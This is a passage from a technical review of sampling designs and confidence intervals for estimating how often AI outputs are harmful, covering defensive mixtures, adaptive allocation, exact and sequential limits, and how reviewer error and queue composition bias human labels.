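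Other work suggests that the scores may have helped little on the election data. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, ran Zrnic and Candès's code on the same survey with different uniform shares. Purely uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than the default share of 0.5. On three other datasets, its intervals were similar and often narrower. Sfyraki and Wang also prove that a constant probability is best among rules that ignore the current item, but the proof does not cover rules that use the item's own score. The labels in these tests were also far more common than harmful outputs, and scores can help much more when harm is rare.

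### When nobody has labeled a missed harm

Li and colleagues' theorem describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. It holds if, among other conditions, the error estimate becomes accurate and the sampling probabilities stay above some positive minimum. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to several predictors with different costs, and its confidence intervals require the same kind of minimum. So the theory behind these tuned designs already assumes some protection against tiny probabilities.

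A similar claim has already proved false for small samples. PPI++, an improved version of prediction-powered inference, multiplies the predictions by a factor estimated from the labels, which should be near zero when the predictions are useless. The PPI++ paper says the method always improves on using the labels alone. Mani and colleagues calculated its exact variance and showed that estimating the factor increases it. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between predictions and labels is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.02 for 2,000. The threshold for 2,000 labels is easy to meet, but a rare harm provides far less information per label than normally distributed data.

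In the blind-spot case, suppose the provider spends 400 of its 2,000 reviews on a uniform burn-in. In about 68% of weeks, the burn-in contains no harmful output from the low band. The provider then has no evidence against the scores. If it bases its error estimates on the scores, the original method chooses ρ = 0.

The minimax version can prevent this, but only if c is large enough. The table shows it applied to the linear path, with a budget of 2,000 reviews and error estimates taken from the scores.

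| c | Uniform share chosen in the blind-spot case | Variance in the blind-spot case, as a multiple of a random sample's | Variance in the original log, as a multiple of a random sample's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.0001 | 0.04 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 23 | 0.25 |

The first value is the true size of the misjudgment in the blind-spot case. It makes the design nearly ideal in that case and only slightly worsens it in the original log, where the scores are right. Even a c about 100 times too small removes most of the damage. But cross-validation can detect only errors that appear in the labels, so a burn-in without missed harms gives no reason to choose any of these values over zero. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to the set of allowed errors and leave the best way to choose that set to future work.

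This agrees with Zhou's proof that no score-based design matches random sampling in every case. Li and colleagues' guarantee depends on learning the errors, which is hardest for the rare harms that a classifier misses. The 1/λ limit is weaker, but it holds without an error estimate.

A provider can combine the two by searching the linear path only from ρ = 0.2 to ρ = 1. The search can then move toward uniform sampling if the labels reveal a blind spot, and the provider still has the protection of a fixed share of 0.2 if they don't.

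*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) also tunes the uniform share, by simulating the labeling many times on a labeled pilot sample. Mixing in uniform sampling mattered most when the original design sampled by the model's uncertainty. OPAL's own sampling rule was stable without much mixing. The tuning also depends on what the pilot happens to contain.

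### Adjusting the allocation during the review

Instead of choosing a design before the main round of reviews, a provider can adjust it after every label. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, begin with the benefit of one more review. If band k has had nₖ reviews, the next one reduces the variance in proportion to

Nₖ²Sₖ²/[nₖ(nₖ + 1)].

If the standard deviations were known, always reviewing the band with the largest formula value would give the best whole-number allocation at every budget. Since they are unknown, TS-Neyman uses Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution for each band's variance. Before each review, it draws one variance per band, puts the draws into the formula and selects the band with the largest result. A band with few labels has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another review, even if all its labels so far are the same.

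One test used five groups in which a model's error rate ranged from 2% to 35%, with budgets from 100 to 2,000 labels:

| Method | Mean squared error as a multiple of ideal Neyman allocation's |
|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 0.99 to 1.14 |
| Gradual adjustment with a shrinking minimum for each group | 1.17 to 1.32 |
| Equal numbers | 1.36 to 1.49 |
| Small pilot, then Neyman's rule | 3.8 to 38 |
| Always the largest estimated benefit | 4.7 to 79 |

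The last two methods treat estimated variances as exact, which is the weakness of small pilots.

TS-Neyman also did well on real comments from the CivilComments dataset, where the goal was to estimate how often a classifier mislabeled them. Of the 2,000 labels, the ideal allocation gave 703 to the 20% of comments the classifier was least confident about. TS-Neyman gave them 695, and the rule that always takes the largest estimated benefit gave them 1,506.

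These error rates are still much higher than the low band's 0.02%. For such a band, the method depends on the prior, its starting assumption about the variance. Suppose the prior counts as two observations with a variance of 0.25, one of the settings Morikawa and colleagues tried in a separate test. After 1,000 harmless labels, a typical draw of the variance is about 0.0005, which corresponds to a harm rate of 0.05%. The classifier's confidence does not affect this figure, so an overconfident score cannot stop the reviews the way it can under the plain rule.

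TS-Neyman requires each label before it chooses the next output, which is difficult when many reviewers work at once. Morikawa and colleagues list batched reviews and delayed labels among its limitations. They also warn that optimizing a single average can leave too few reviews for groups that matter for safety or fairness, and they advise setting a minimum number of reviews for each stratum.

To limit the variance, those quotas should be proportional to band size, as in the defensive mixture for score bands. With λ = 0.2, the quotas total 400 of the 2,000 reviews, including 380 for the low band, and the adaptive rule can assign the other 1,600 freely across all three bands.

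*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) describes an adaptive method that also uses an AI model's predictions. It divides labels among many tasks according to how much variation remains after correcting the predictions, and estimates that variation during labeling. In a simulation, the method matched the error of a uniform division with up to 22.7% fewer labels. On a real survey with 68 questions, the saving was at most 4.5%. The remaining variance differed by a factor of ten between questions, so the standard deviations differed by a factor of only about three.

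Learning the variances also uses up labels. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) separates two losses from adjusting an experiment after a pilot, one from departing from Neyman's ideal probabilities and the other from errors in the pilot's estimated averages. Adjusting beats uniform assignment only if these losses add up to less than the gain the ideal probabilities would bring.

Good scores available from the start can help a provider more than what it learns from a few hundred labels. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a test in which sampling by the square root of a score, with 100 or 200 labels, had about a twelfth of the mean squared error of random sampling. An adaptive stratified method did about as well as random sampling with 200 to 600 labels.

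### A uniform share that shrinks

A mixture can keep its protection while its score-based part is updated using new labels. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns tests of how language models work internally, draws a fixed share from the target distribution at every step and lets the other part depend on all earlier results in any way. The weights still have a fixed upper limit and the estimate is unbiased, as long as the design for each draw is set before its result is known. A provider could therefore review outputs in daily batches, redesign the score-based part each evening and keep λ at 0.2 throughout.

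It might also reduce λ as it learns more. *Safe adaptive importance sampling* (Delyon and Portier, 2019) studies this for computer simulations. Its method draws from a mixture of a distribution learned from the earlier weighted draws and a "safe" distribution that covers the whole space. In one illustration, the safe share is 1 for the first 500 draws, 0.1 for the next 500 and 0.05 for the 500 after that.

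If the safe share falls to zero slowly enough, the final estimate provably has the same large-sample variance as if the learned distribution had been perfect from the start. Roughly, the share has to stay larger than the remaining error in the learned distribution. If it falls faster, the method may stop exploring before finding every important region.

How quickly a provider should reduce its uniform share depends on an error that it cannot measure in a blind spot. Delyon and Portier's target also stays the same throughout the simulation, while users can find a new way to elicit harmful outputs in any week. A provider that reduces its uniform share should therefore set a minimum for it instead of letting it approach zero.

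## How should uncertainty be reported when few harms are found?

The 1/λ limit describes how far estimates stray over many samples. A provider that publishes a weekly harm rate also needs a confidence interval calculated from that week's labels. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in at least 95% of samples.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, with the standard error estimated from the sample. Dobi and colleagues report such intervals at Pinterest, where a language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy. With 2,000 human reviews and a rare harm, the same method can fail badly even though the variance is bounded.

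### A band in which reviewers find nothing

In the blind-spot case, a defensive mixture with λ = 0.2 assigns 409 reviews to the low band, and reviewers find no harm there in two weeks out of three. In those weeks, the usual formula estimates the low band's variance as zero, because it calculates each band's variance from Ĥₖ(1 − Ĥₖ). The low band holds 95% of the log but adds nothing to the standard error, so the interval runs from about 0.10% to 0.15%, below the true rate of 0.2175%.

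If reviewers find one harmful output in the low band, the interval runs from below zero to about 0.8% and includes the true rate. The supposed 95% interval contains the true rate in only about 34% of weeks, compared with about 93% for the same formula with 2,000 uniform reviews.

Pinterest also uses the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing labels and measures how much the estimate changes. It handles uneven weights better, but it can't help when a band's labels are all harmless, because every new sample drawn from them is harmless too.

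The usual interval assumes that the estimate's errors follow a bell curve. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) bounds the error of this assumption by a constant divided by √(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of reviews and p is the true rate. When p is small, np(1 − p) is close to np, the expected number of harmful outputs in the sample. That number is 4.35 for the uniform sample and 0.4 for the low band of the mixture, so the total number of reviews is a poor guide to whether the interval is reliable.

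### What a clean sample proves

An exact limit avoids the bell curve. If a band's harm rate were U, the chance of n harmless labels in a row would be (1 − U)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

This is the zero-harm case of a method Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, which also gives limits when reviewers find harm. If 409 reviews find no harm, the upper limit is 0.73%. The low band makes up 95% of the log, so it adds about 0.7 percentage points to the overall limit, more than three times the true rate.

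A clean sample must be large to rule out rare harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that 520 tests with no harmful answers (the size of the AdvBench benchmark) give an upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate, and that 2,100 give 0.14%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which concerns false alarms from detectors of AI-written text, finds that a limit below 0.1% requires 2,995 clean reviews.

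Kaur also measures how much a clean sample should change someone's mind by comparing its probability under two possible harm rates. Suppose the provider wants to know whether the low band's rate is still 0.02% or has risen to 0.1%. A clean sample of 409 is 0.72 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, so it reduces the odds of a rise by only 28%. One harmful output among the 409 would multiply those odds by 3.6. Reducing the odds tenfold would take about 2,900 clean reviews.

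For more common harms, a clean sample can be stronger evidence than a harmful answer. Kaur compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% and finds that 520 clean tests provide 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer.

### Combining the bands

A provider can calculate an exact upper limit for each of the three bands and add them up, weighting each limit by its band's share of the log. Any of the limits could be wrong, so the provider has to divide the 5% chance of error among them. In a typical blind-spot week, reviewers find no harmful outputs in the low band, five in the middle band and 122 in the high band. If each band gets a third of the 5%, the overall upper limit is 1.12%. If the low band gets 4 percentage points and the others get 0.5 each, the overall limit is 0.93%. The provider must choose the split before seeing the labels.

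By comparison, a uniform sample of 2,000 would typically contain four harmful outputs, which gives an upper limit of 0.46%.

Adding limits can cancel the benefit of good scores too. In the original log, where the scores are right, the mixture's variance is a quarter of a random sample's. But in a typical week, reviewers find no harmful outputs in the low band, one in the middle band and 35 in the high band, which gives an upper limit of 0.46% with the same uneven split. A uniform sample with three harmful outputs gives 0.39%. If the provider knew the exact rates in the middle and high bands, the mixture's limit would be 0.31%, so much of the loss comes from how the limits are combined.

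Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, calculates this loss for a simplified case with J groups of equal size. Adding the groups' separate limits makes the interval at least √J times as wide as one from a single pooled sample, so matching the pooled precision takes about J times as many reviews. The extra reviews are worthwhile only if the provider needs a separate interval for each group.

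Hait also describes a sharper method by Spertus, Sridhar and Stark. To test an overall rate, it tests every combination of band rates that would produce that rate, using the combined evidence from all the bands. It rejects the overall rate only if the data rule out every combination. Adding the bands' separate limits gives a looser limit than necessary, mainly because it allows for all the bands being at their worst at once, and this method avoids that.

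The best way to divide reviews among bands also depends on how the interval is calculated. Hait shows that if a provider adds up band intervals whose widths shrink with the square root of the number of reviews, each band's reviews should be proportional to (WₖSₖ)^(2/3) instead of WₖSₖ. In the original log, this would cut the low band's reviews from 1,444 to about 1,200. But the limit for a clean band is inversely proportional to the number of reviews, not its square root, and Hait warns against applying the rule to groups with almost no variation. A provider that expects a clean low band should therefore not use the rule to take reviews away from that band.

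### Limits based on the largest weight

The provider could instead pool all the weighted labels and use the fact that none exceeds 1/λ. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, needs only this maximum. For n independent draws, the 95% upper limit is

Ĥ + (1/λ)√(ln 20/(2n)).

With 2,000 reviews and λ = 0.2, the second term is 13.7 percentage points. The inequality allows for the worst possible distribution of labels, in which half the draws have the maximum weight and half have zero, even though harmful outputs are rare.

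Empirical Bernstein bounds use the variance V of the weighted labels in the sample. In a version published by Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil in 2009, the upper limit is

Ĥ + √(2V ln 40/n) + (1/λ) × 7 ln 40/(3(n − 1)).

The middle term is small when the labels vary little. The last term allows for large weights that the sample may have missed, and adds 2.2 points here.

The next table compares upper limits for the typical blind-spot week and for a uniform sample with four harmful outputs. The last two rows treat the reviews as independent draws.

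| Method for the 95% upper limit | Defensive mixture, λ = 0.2 | Uniform sample |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0.14% (too low) | 0.36% |
| Exact limits, most of the error allowed for the low band | 0.93% | 0.46% (one band) |
| Empirical Bernstein | 2.3% | 0.90% |
| Hoeffding | 13.8% | 2.9% |

For rare harms, the exact limits are far more useful than the general inequalities because they use the fact that every label is 0 or 1. The general inequalities also work for weighted labels and harms graded by severity.

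Choi and colleagues give a version of Hoeffding's inequality for score bands. It reduces the mixture's limit to about 5.9%, because only the low band's labels have large weights. They point out that allocating reviews in proportion to band size minimizes this bound, so a provider that chose its design to minimize the bound would ignore the scores. In their experiments, large errors were always rarer than the bound allowed.

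### Effective sample size and harms found

Kish's effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it is the same whether or not reviewers find harm in the low band. Under the blind-spot mixture, it is about 453 out of 2,000 every week. In the original log, it is about 1,680, or 84% of the reviews, which is high even though reviewers find no harm in the low band in 74% of those weeks.

Kish's formula can also understate precision, because it doesn't account for how well the scores separate harmful outputs from harmless ones. With correct scores, the mixture is as precise as about 8,100 uniform reviews, nearly five times the figure the formula gives.

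Dobi and colleagues advise teams setting up a new measurement to record the effective sample size, the number of violating items and the width of the interval during a pilot. For rare policies, they write, the number of violating items is what limits precision.

The total number of harmful outputs found can also mislead. The typical blind-spot sample contains 127 harmful outputs, but none from the low band, which holds 44% of the harm. A provider should therefore publish the number of reviews and harmful outputs for each band, along with the effective sample size. Readers can then see that the low band's rate is based on 409 reviews that found no harmful outputs, and can calculate its upper limit themselves.

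### Intervals that allow early stopping

All these limits assume that the provider fixed the number of reviews in advance. Staff may instead want to stop once the interval is narrow enough, or continue after a surprising result. If they recalculate an ordinary 95% interval after every label and stop when they like the result, each recalculation adds a chance of error, and the total chance can be far above 5%.

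A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each review, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so staff can stop reviewing at any time for any reason. Election auditors use the same idea. *RiLACS* (2021) describes audits that check randomly chosen ballots and end as soon as the whole interval supports the announced result.

One way to build a confidence sequence is through betting. To test a candidate rate m, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the true rate is lower. After each review, the gambler's money is multiplied by

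1 + b(m − z),

where z is the weighted label and b is a stake chosen before the label is known. If m is the true rate, the game is fair, and an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 says that the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The provider can therefore rule out m as soon as the gambler has $20. The highest rate that survives is the upper limit, and a second gambler who bets in the other direction gives a lower one.

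The gambler must never be able to go into debt, so the stake b can be at most 1/(largest weight − m). In a uniform sample, the largest weight is 1. If the gambler bets the maximum and all 2,000 labels are harmless, the upper limit is 0.15%, exactly the Clopper–Pearson limit, but the gambler would lose all the money on a single harmful output. With half the maximum stake, the gambler loses half the money on a harmful output, and the upper limit after 2,000 harmless labels is 0.30%. The smaller stake therefore lets the gambler keep betting after a harmful output but makes the limit less precise.

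Large weights can widen the interval by limiting the stake. Under a mixture with λ = 0.2, a weight can be as high as 5, so the maximum stake is about a fifth as large. Even with the maximum stake, 2,000 reviews that find no harm give an upper limit of 0.75%. More generally, Hait notes that a design with low variance can produce a wider confidence sequence if its largest weight is too high. A larger uniform share can therefore narrow the interval even where it slightly raises the variance.

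### Weighted audits of financial records

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, use this betting method to estimate how much of a company's reported money is misstated. An AI system predicts how badly each transaction is misstated. An auditor checks transactions one at a time and stops when the interval is as narrow as required.

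They propose two ways to choose transactions. One method samples in proportion to the reported value, which limits the largest weight. The other method samples in proportion to the reported value times the predicted misstatement. Its estimate would have zero variance if the predictions were perfect, and in simulations with predictions within 10% of the truth, it gave narrower intervals and needed fewer audits.

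The second design needs guaranteed limits on how wrong the predictions can be. Without those limits, the auditor must assume a very large maximum weight and can make only tiny bets. For predictions of unknown quality, Shekhar and colleagues sample by value and use the predictions as a control variate, with a coefficient learned from earlier audits. In simulations, this saved many audits when the predictions were good, and the learned coefficient removed their influence when they were poor.

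If every output counts equally, the first design becomes uniform sampling and the second becomes sampling in proportion to risk. A defensive mixture is a third option that uses the scores to choose the sample, but its uniform share sets the maximum weight in advance.

### ATLAS: a mixture with a confidence sequence

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, combine Neyman allocation, a uniform share and a confidence sequence in ATLAS, a system that estimates how many labels in a dataset are wrong. Their main case is a set of 33,403 wildlife records from camera traps in Kenya, where landowners' payments depend on which species the cameras record.

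ATLAS groups records by their existing label and sometimes by other information. It predicts each group's error rate, starting at 50% and updating the prediction after every expert review. It then uses these predictions to choose the next group to review by defensive Neyman allocation with λ = 0.3, recalculating the allocation each time for the records still unreviewed. ATLAS picks a random record from that group, uses the expert's label to correct the predicted error rate for the whole dataset, and updates the bets. Bad predictions can widen the interval but do not invalidate it.

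Lin and colleagues counted the reviews needed for an interval of ±2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. They ran each method 100 times on four datasets: the Kenyan records, two sets of labeled images (CIFAR-10N and ReImageNet) and a set of news texts with labeled names (CleanCoNLL). The table shows medians.

| Method | Kenya | CIFAR-10N | ReImageNet | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, 30% uniform | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
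| ATLAS, all uniform | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, by predicted error | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | 1,671 | 1,575 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, uniform with control variate | 2,016 | 2,404 | 2,631 | 233 |
| Usual formula with the true variance, uniform | 1,481 | 1,434 | 748 | 119 |

The first two rows differ only in how records are chosen, so comparing them shows the effect of the mixture. With the mixture, the method needed 26% fewer reviews on the Kenyan data, 19% fewer on CIFAR-10N, 9% fewer on ReImageNet and 4% fewer on CleanCoNLL.

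The methods of Shekhar and colleagues differ from ATLAS in more than the mixture. Their control-variate method also samples uniformly, yet it needed about two and a half times as many reviews as uniform ATLAS on the Kenyan data. That gap must come from how the methods use predictions and place bets. Their other method has no uniform share, and it also samples in proportion to predicted error instead of using Neyman's rule. The median on CleanCoNLL was only 233 reviews, but a quarter of the runs failed to reach the target within 5,000 reviews, while every ATLAS run reached it.

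Lin and colleagues also tried uniform shares from 0.05 to 1. A share of 0.3 was best on CIFAR-10N and came within 22 reviews of the best on the Kenyan data and within six on ReImageNet. On CleanCoNLL, a share of about 0.7 was best, which they attribute to the dataset's very uneven mix of labels. With such a mix, early predictions can send too many reviews to the wrong groups. On the whole, the results are consistent with Hesterberg's advice on the uniform share.

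Overconfident predictions did more damage. Doubling the predicted log-odds on the Kenyan data, which pushes every prediction toward 0 or 1, cut the saving from 26% to 8%. Quadrupling them made ATLAS 43% slower than uniform sampling, although the groups with the most uncertain labels still ranked highest. When Lin and colleagues reversed the ranking throughout, the median rose to 4,441 reviews, 2.5 times the 1,775 for uniform sampling with the same predictions. That ratio is consistent with the mixture's limit of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times the variance of uniform sampling. With the ranking reversed, 35 of the 100 runs missed the target.

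Another experiment on the Kenyan data shows why it matters that an interval holds at every check. Lin and colleagues estimated species diversity with a Bayesian model, which needed a median of only 250 reviews, compared with 1,625 for the confidence sequence. The model's intervals contained the true value when sampling stopped in 96 of 100 runs, but they contained it at every check until then in only 71. Someone who stopped for another reason, such as running out of money, would have had less assurance that the interval contained the true value.

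The ±2-point target is far too coarse for rare harms. The error rate was about 18% on the Kenyan data but 1.2% on CleanCoNLL, where an interval that wide can include zero. With the exact limit, 74 reviews that find no harmful outputs give an interval from 0% to 4%, which meets the target. Measuring a harm rate of 0.1415% to within a tenth of its value would require an interval about 140 times narrower, and Lin and colleagues did not test ATLAS near that precision.

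## Does the guarantee survive reviewers' errors?

The 1/λ limit and the exact intervals assume that every label is correct, but real reviewers miss some harms and label some harmless outputs as harmful. If an output would get the same label however it reached the reviewer, the limit still holds, but for the rate reviewers would report rather than the true rate. If the label depends on how the output reached the reviewer, the estimate can be wrong on average, and a larger uniform share does not fix this.

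### The rate that reviewers would report

Let r be the reviewers' recall, the share of harmful outputs they catch, and f their false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs they label harmful. If they read the whole log, they would report a rate of

M = rH + f(1 − H).

Suppose recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 0.2%. In the blind-spot case, where the true rate is 0.2175%, M is the sum of 0.174% from harmful outputs that reviewers catch and 0.200% from harmless outputs they mislabel, or about 0.37%. These reviewers judge 499 of every 500 harmless outputs correctly, yet more than half of the outputs they label harmful are harmless. Every design with correct weights gives about 0.37% on average, and more reviews bring the estimate closer to that figure rather than to the true rate.

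The proof of the variance limit requires each label to be 0 or 1 but not to be correct, so the limit holds with M in place of H. Mistakes make the scores less useful, because false positives are spread across the whole log and the scores cannot predict them. In the original log, where the scores are right, these error rates raise the variance of the defensive mixture with λ = 0.2 from 25% to 85% of a random sample's. In the blind-spot case, they raise it from 2.05 to 3.3 times a random sample's, still under the limit of 5.

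Most of this comes from the low band. One output mistakenly labeled harmful there adds 0.23 percentage points to the estimate, which is more than the true rate. Among the 409 low-band reviews, reviewers make an average of 0.8 such mistakes a week and correctly find 0.3 harmful outputs, so about 70% of their reports of harm in that band are wrong.

Dobi and colleagues express the bias as a fraction of the true rate:

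(M − H)/H = f/H − (1 − r + f).

Poor recall can lower the estimate by at most 100%, but false positives raise it by a fraction of about f/H, which grows without limit as the true rate H approaches zero. When H is 0.1%, a false-positive rate f of 0.1% and a recall r of 90% give an estimate 90% too high. The two kinds of error cancel when H equals f/(1 − r + f), which is about 1% for these reviewers. The estimate is too high when H is below that value and too low when H is above it.

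False positives also make changes in the true rate look smaller. Between the original log and the blind-spot case, the true rate rises by 54%, from 0.1415% to 0.2175%, but the rate according to reviewers rises by only 19%, from 0.31% to 0.37%.

### Correcting for known error rates

If r and f are known, solving the equation for H removes the bias:

H = (M − f)/(r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.374% − 0.2%)/0.798, or 0.2175%.

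In practice the provider has to estimate both error rates, usually by having experts relabel some outputs. If those estimates are independent of the main one,

variance ≈ [Var(M̂) + Ĥ² Var(r̂) + (1 − Ĥ)² Var(f̂)]/(r − f)².

The uncertainty in recall hardly matters when harm is rare, because the variance of the recall estimate is multiplied by H². Estimating recall from 100 harmful outputs adds a standard error of only 0.011 percentage points. The uncertainty in the false-positive rate carries over almost in full to the estimated harm rate. Estimating the false-positive rate from 2,000 harmless outputs adds 0.125 points, and experts would have to check about 66,000 harmless outputs to reduce this to a tenth of the harm rate. Dobi and colleagues therefore set the size of their validation samples by the number of harmless items.

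The corrected estimate would be unreliable in a single week even if r and f were known exactly. In about 32% of weeks, reviewers label no outputs in the low band harmful. The measured rate is then about 0.11%, below the false-positive rate, and the corrected harm rate is about −0.12%. The provider can report zero instead, but replacing only the negative estimates biases the average upward.

The validation outputs must come from the same sampling design as the rest, because error rates usually differ between bands. Suppose reviewers mislabel 0.1% of harmless outputs in the low band, 1% in the middle band and 5% in the high band, where harmless outputs look most like harmful ones. The false-positive rate is then 0.16% for the whole log but 1.8% for the mixture's queue, because most of the harmless outputs in the queue come from the middle and high bands. A provider that put 1.8% into the formula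 would estimate a harm rate of about −1.9%.

Pinterest avoids this by validating a random subsample of the sampled items and applying the same inverse-probability weights to the results. The weighted error rates are then right on average, though the low band again has few labels with large weights. Recall in the low band is almost impossible to measure, because even if experts reread all 409 low-band outputs every week, they would find a harm that the reviewers had missed only about once in 12 weeks.

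Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but it applies the correction when the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, the estimated false-positive rate is more than half the measured rate.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, note that the Rogan–Gladen correction is sensitive to noise in the estimated error rates when human labels are few. Their method estimates the failure rate and a model judge's two error rates together, and keeps each error rate within a 75% interval calculated from the human labels. This constraint adds some bias but reduces variance. A version with separate error rates for each level of judge confidence had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when labels were few.

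The intervals would be too wide to restrict much in the provider's case. If experts checked 2,000 harmless outputs and found four mislabeled, the 75% interval for the false-positive rate would run from 0.13% to 0.38%, a range wider than the harm rate.

### How far experts agree about harm

The correction treats the experts' labels as correct, but experts often disagree. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that experts who rated the model's responses agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

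A percentage like this depends heavily on how common harm is among the rated items. Two reviewers with the error rates above who make their mistakes independently would agree on 99.5% of a random sample from the blind-spot case, because nearly everything in it is harmless. But when one of them labeled an output harmful, the other would agree only 37% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would be 0.37.

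Studies that use chance-corrected measures differ widely:

- *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations on five safety dimensions with a structured rubric. Their agreement was 0.77, and agreement between clinicians and model judges was about as high.
- In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots on adolescents' mental health conversations, agreement among three clinicians was 0.55. They differed mainly on whether a safety criterion applied to a conversation at all.
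- *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses on eight factors. Despite shared instructions and a calibrated rubric, agreement was only 0.09 to 0.30, and disagreement was concentrated on suicide and self-harm.

The studies used different measures, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Their results show that a detailed rubric can work, but that a rubric is not always enough.

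The psychiatrists also disagreed systematically. Each followed a coherent clinical philosophy, and their average ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Adding raters would not remove such differences, because the panel's average depends on which philosophies its members follow. The written policy has to settle them, or the provider has to define the harm rate as the rate a specified panel would report.

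Systematic differences between reviewers also make random assignment of outputs important. Suppose one reviewer has a false-positive rate of 0.4% instead of 0.2%. If that reviewer handles the whole low band, the estimate rises by 0.19 percentage points on average, compared with 0.02 points if the same reviewer handles a random tenth of every band.

### When the queue changes the labels

So far, each output has had the same chance of a harmful label under every design. That fails if reviewers judge an output partly by what else they have been reading. Let yᵢ(s) be the label that output i gets when the sample is s. The estimate's average is then

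(1/N) Σ E[yᵢ(s) | i is in s],

which depends on the design. Two designs with perfect weights can give different answers for the same log.

The designs here produce queues with very different shares of harmful outputs. In the blind-spot case, about 6% of the outputs in the mixture's queue are harmful, compared with 0.2% in a random sample. Experiments on rare targets show that such a difference can change people's judgments, though not always in the same direction.

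Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the miss rate rose from 7% when half the images contained a target to 30% when 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect with letters, road hazards, luggage scans and mammograms.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the session where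 half the cases were cancers.

If reviewers of AI outputs missed cases at the same rates as the radiologists, they would catch 70% of the harmful outputs in a queue with 0.2% harm and 88% in a queue with 6%. Ignoring false positives, the estimated harm rate for the blind-spot log would then be 0.15% under the design that produces the first queue and 0.19% under the other. The actual difference in recall would probably not be the same, because half the cases in the radiologists' second session were cancers.

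Other experiments found the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Neither warning them about the change nor paying them to be consistent prevented this. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer ambiguous dots blue.

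One of the seven studies used a task similar to reviewing AI outputs. Participants read 240 research proposals and decided whether each study should go ahead. After clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. On this evidence, an enriched queue would make borderline outputs look harmless by comparison, and reviewers would label fewer of them harmful than they would in a random sample.

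Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, produced both effects with the same dots. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people who learned after each answer whether it was right became less willing to call a dot blue, and people who got no feedback became more willing. Both groups moved the boundary between the categories, while their ability to tell the colors apart barely changed. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how rarely they answer "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who did the version with feedback first kept their stricter standard in the version without it.

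None of these experiments tested content moderators or reviewers of AI outputs, and *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, perhaps because its task was easy. A provider therefore cannot predict how its queue affects labels, but it can measure the effect using the method of Evans and colleagues, by placing known harmful outputs in queues with different proportions of harmful outputs.

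Such a test would need about 80 harmful outputs added to each queue to distinguish a recall of 88% from one of 70% with reasonable reliability. But a random queue of 2,000 has only about four harmful outputs, so adding even four more each week doubles their share. At that pace the test takes 20 weeks, and reviewers must also read a full random queue every week.

The provider should shuffle outputs from all bands and both parts of the mixture into one queue, which takes almost no extra work. If reviewers read the bands one after another, they would see 122 harmful outputs among 609 in the high band and usually none among the 409 in the low band, and might apply a different standard in each. Shuffling lets them see outputs from every band in the same mix, but that mix still has a much higher share of harmful outputs than a random sample. If a new classifier changes that share, reviewers' standards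 may shift, and the estimated rate of harm may change even when the actual rate in the log has not.

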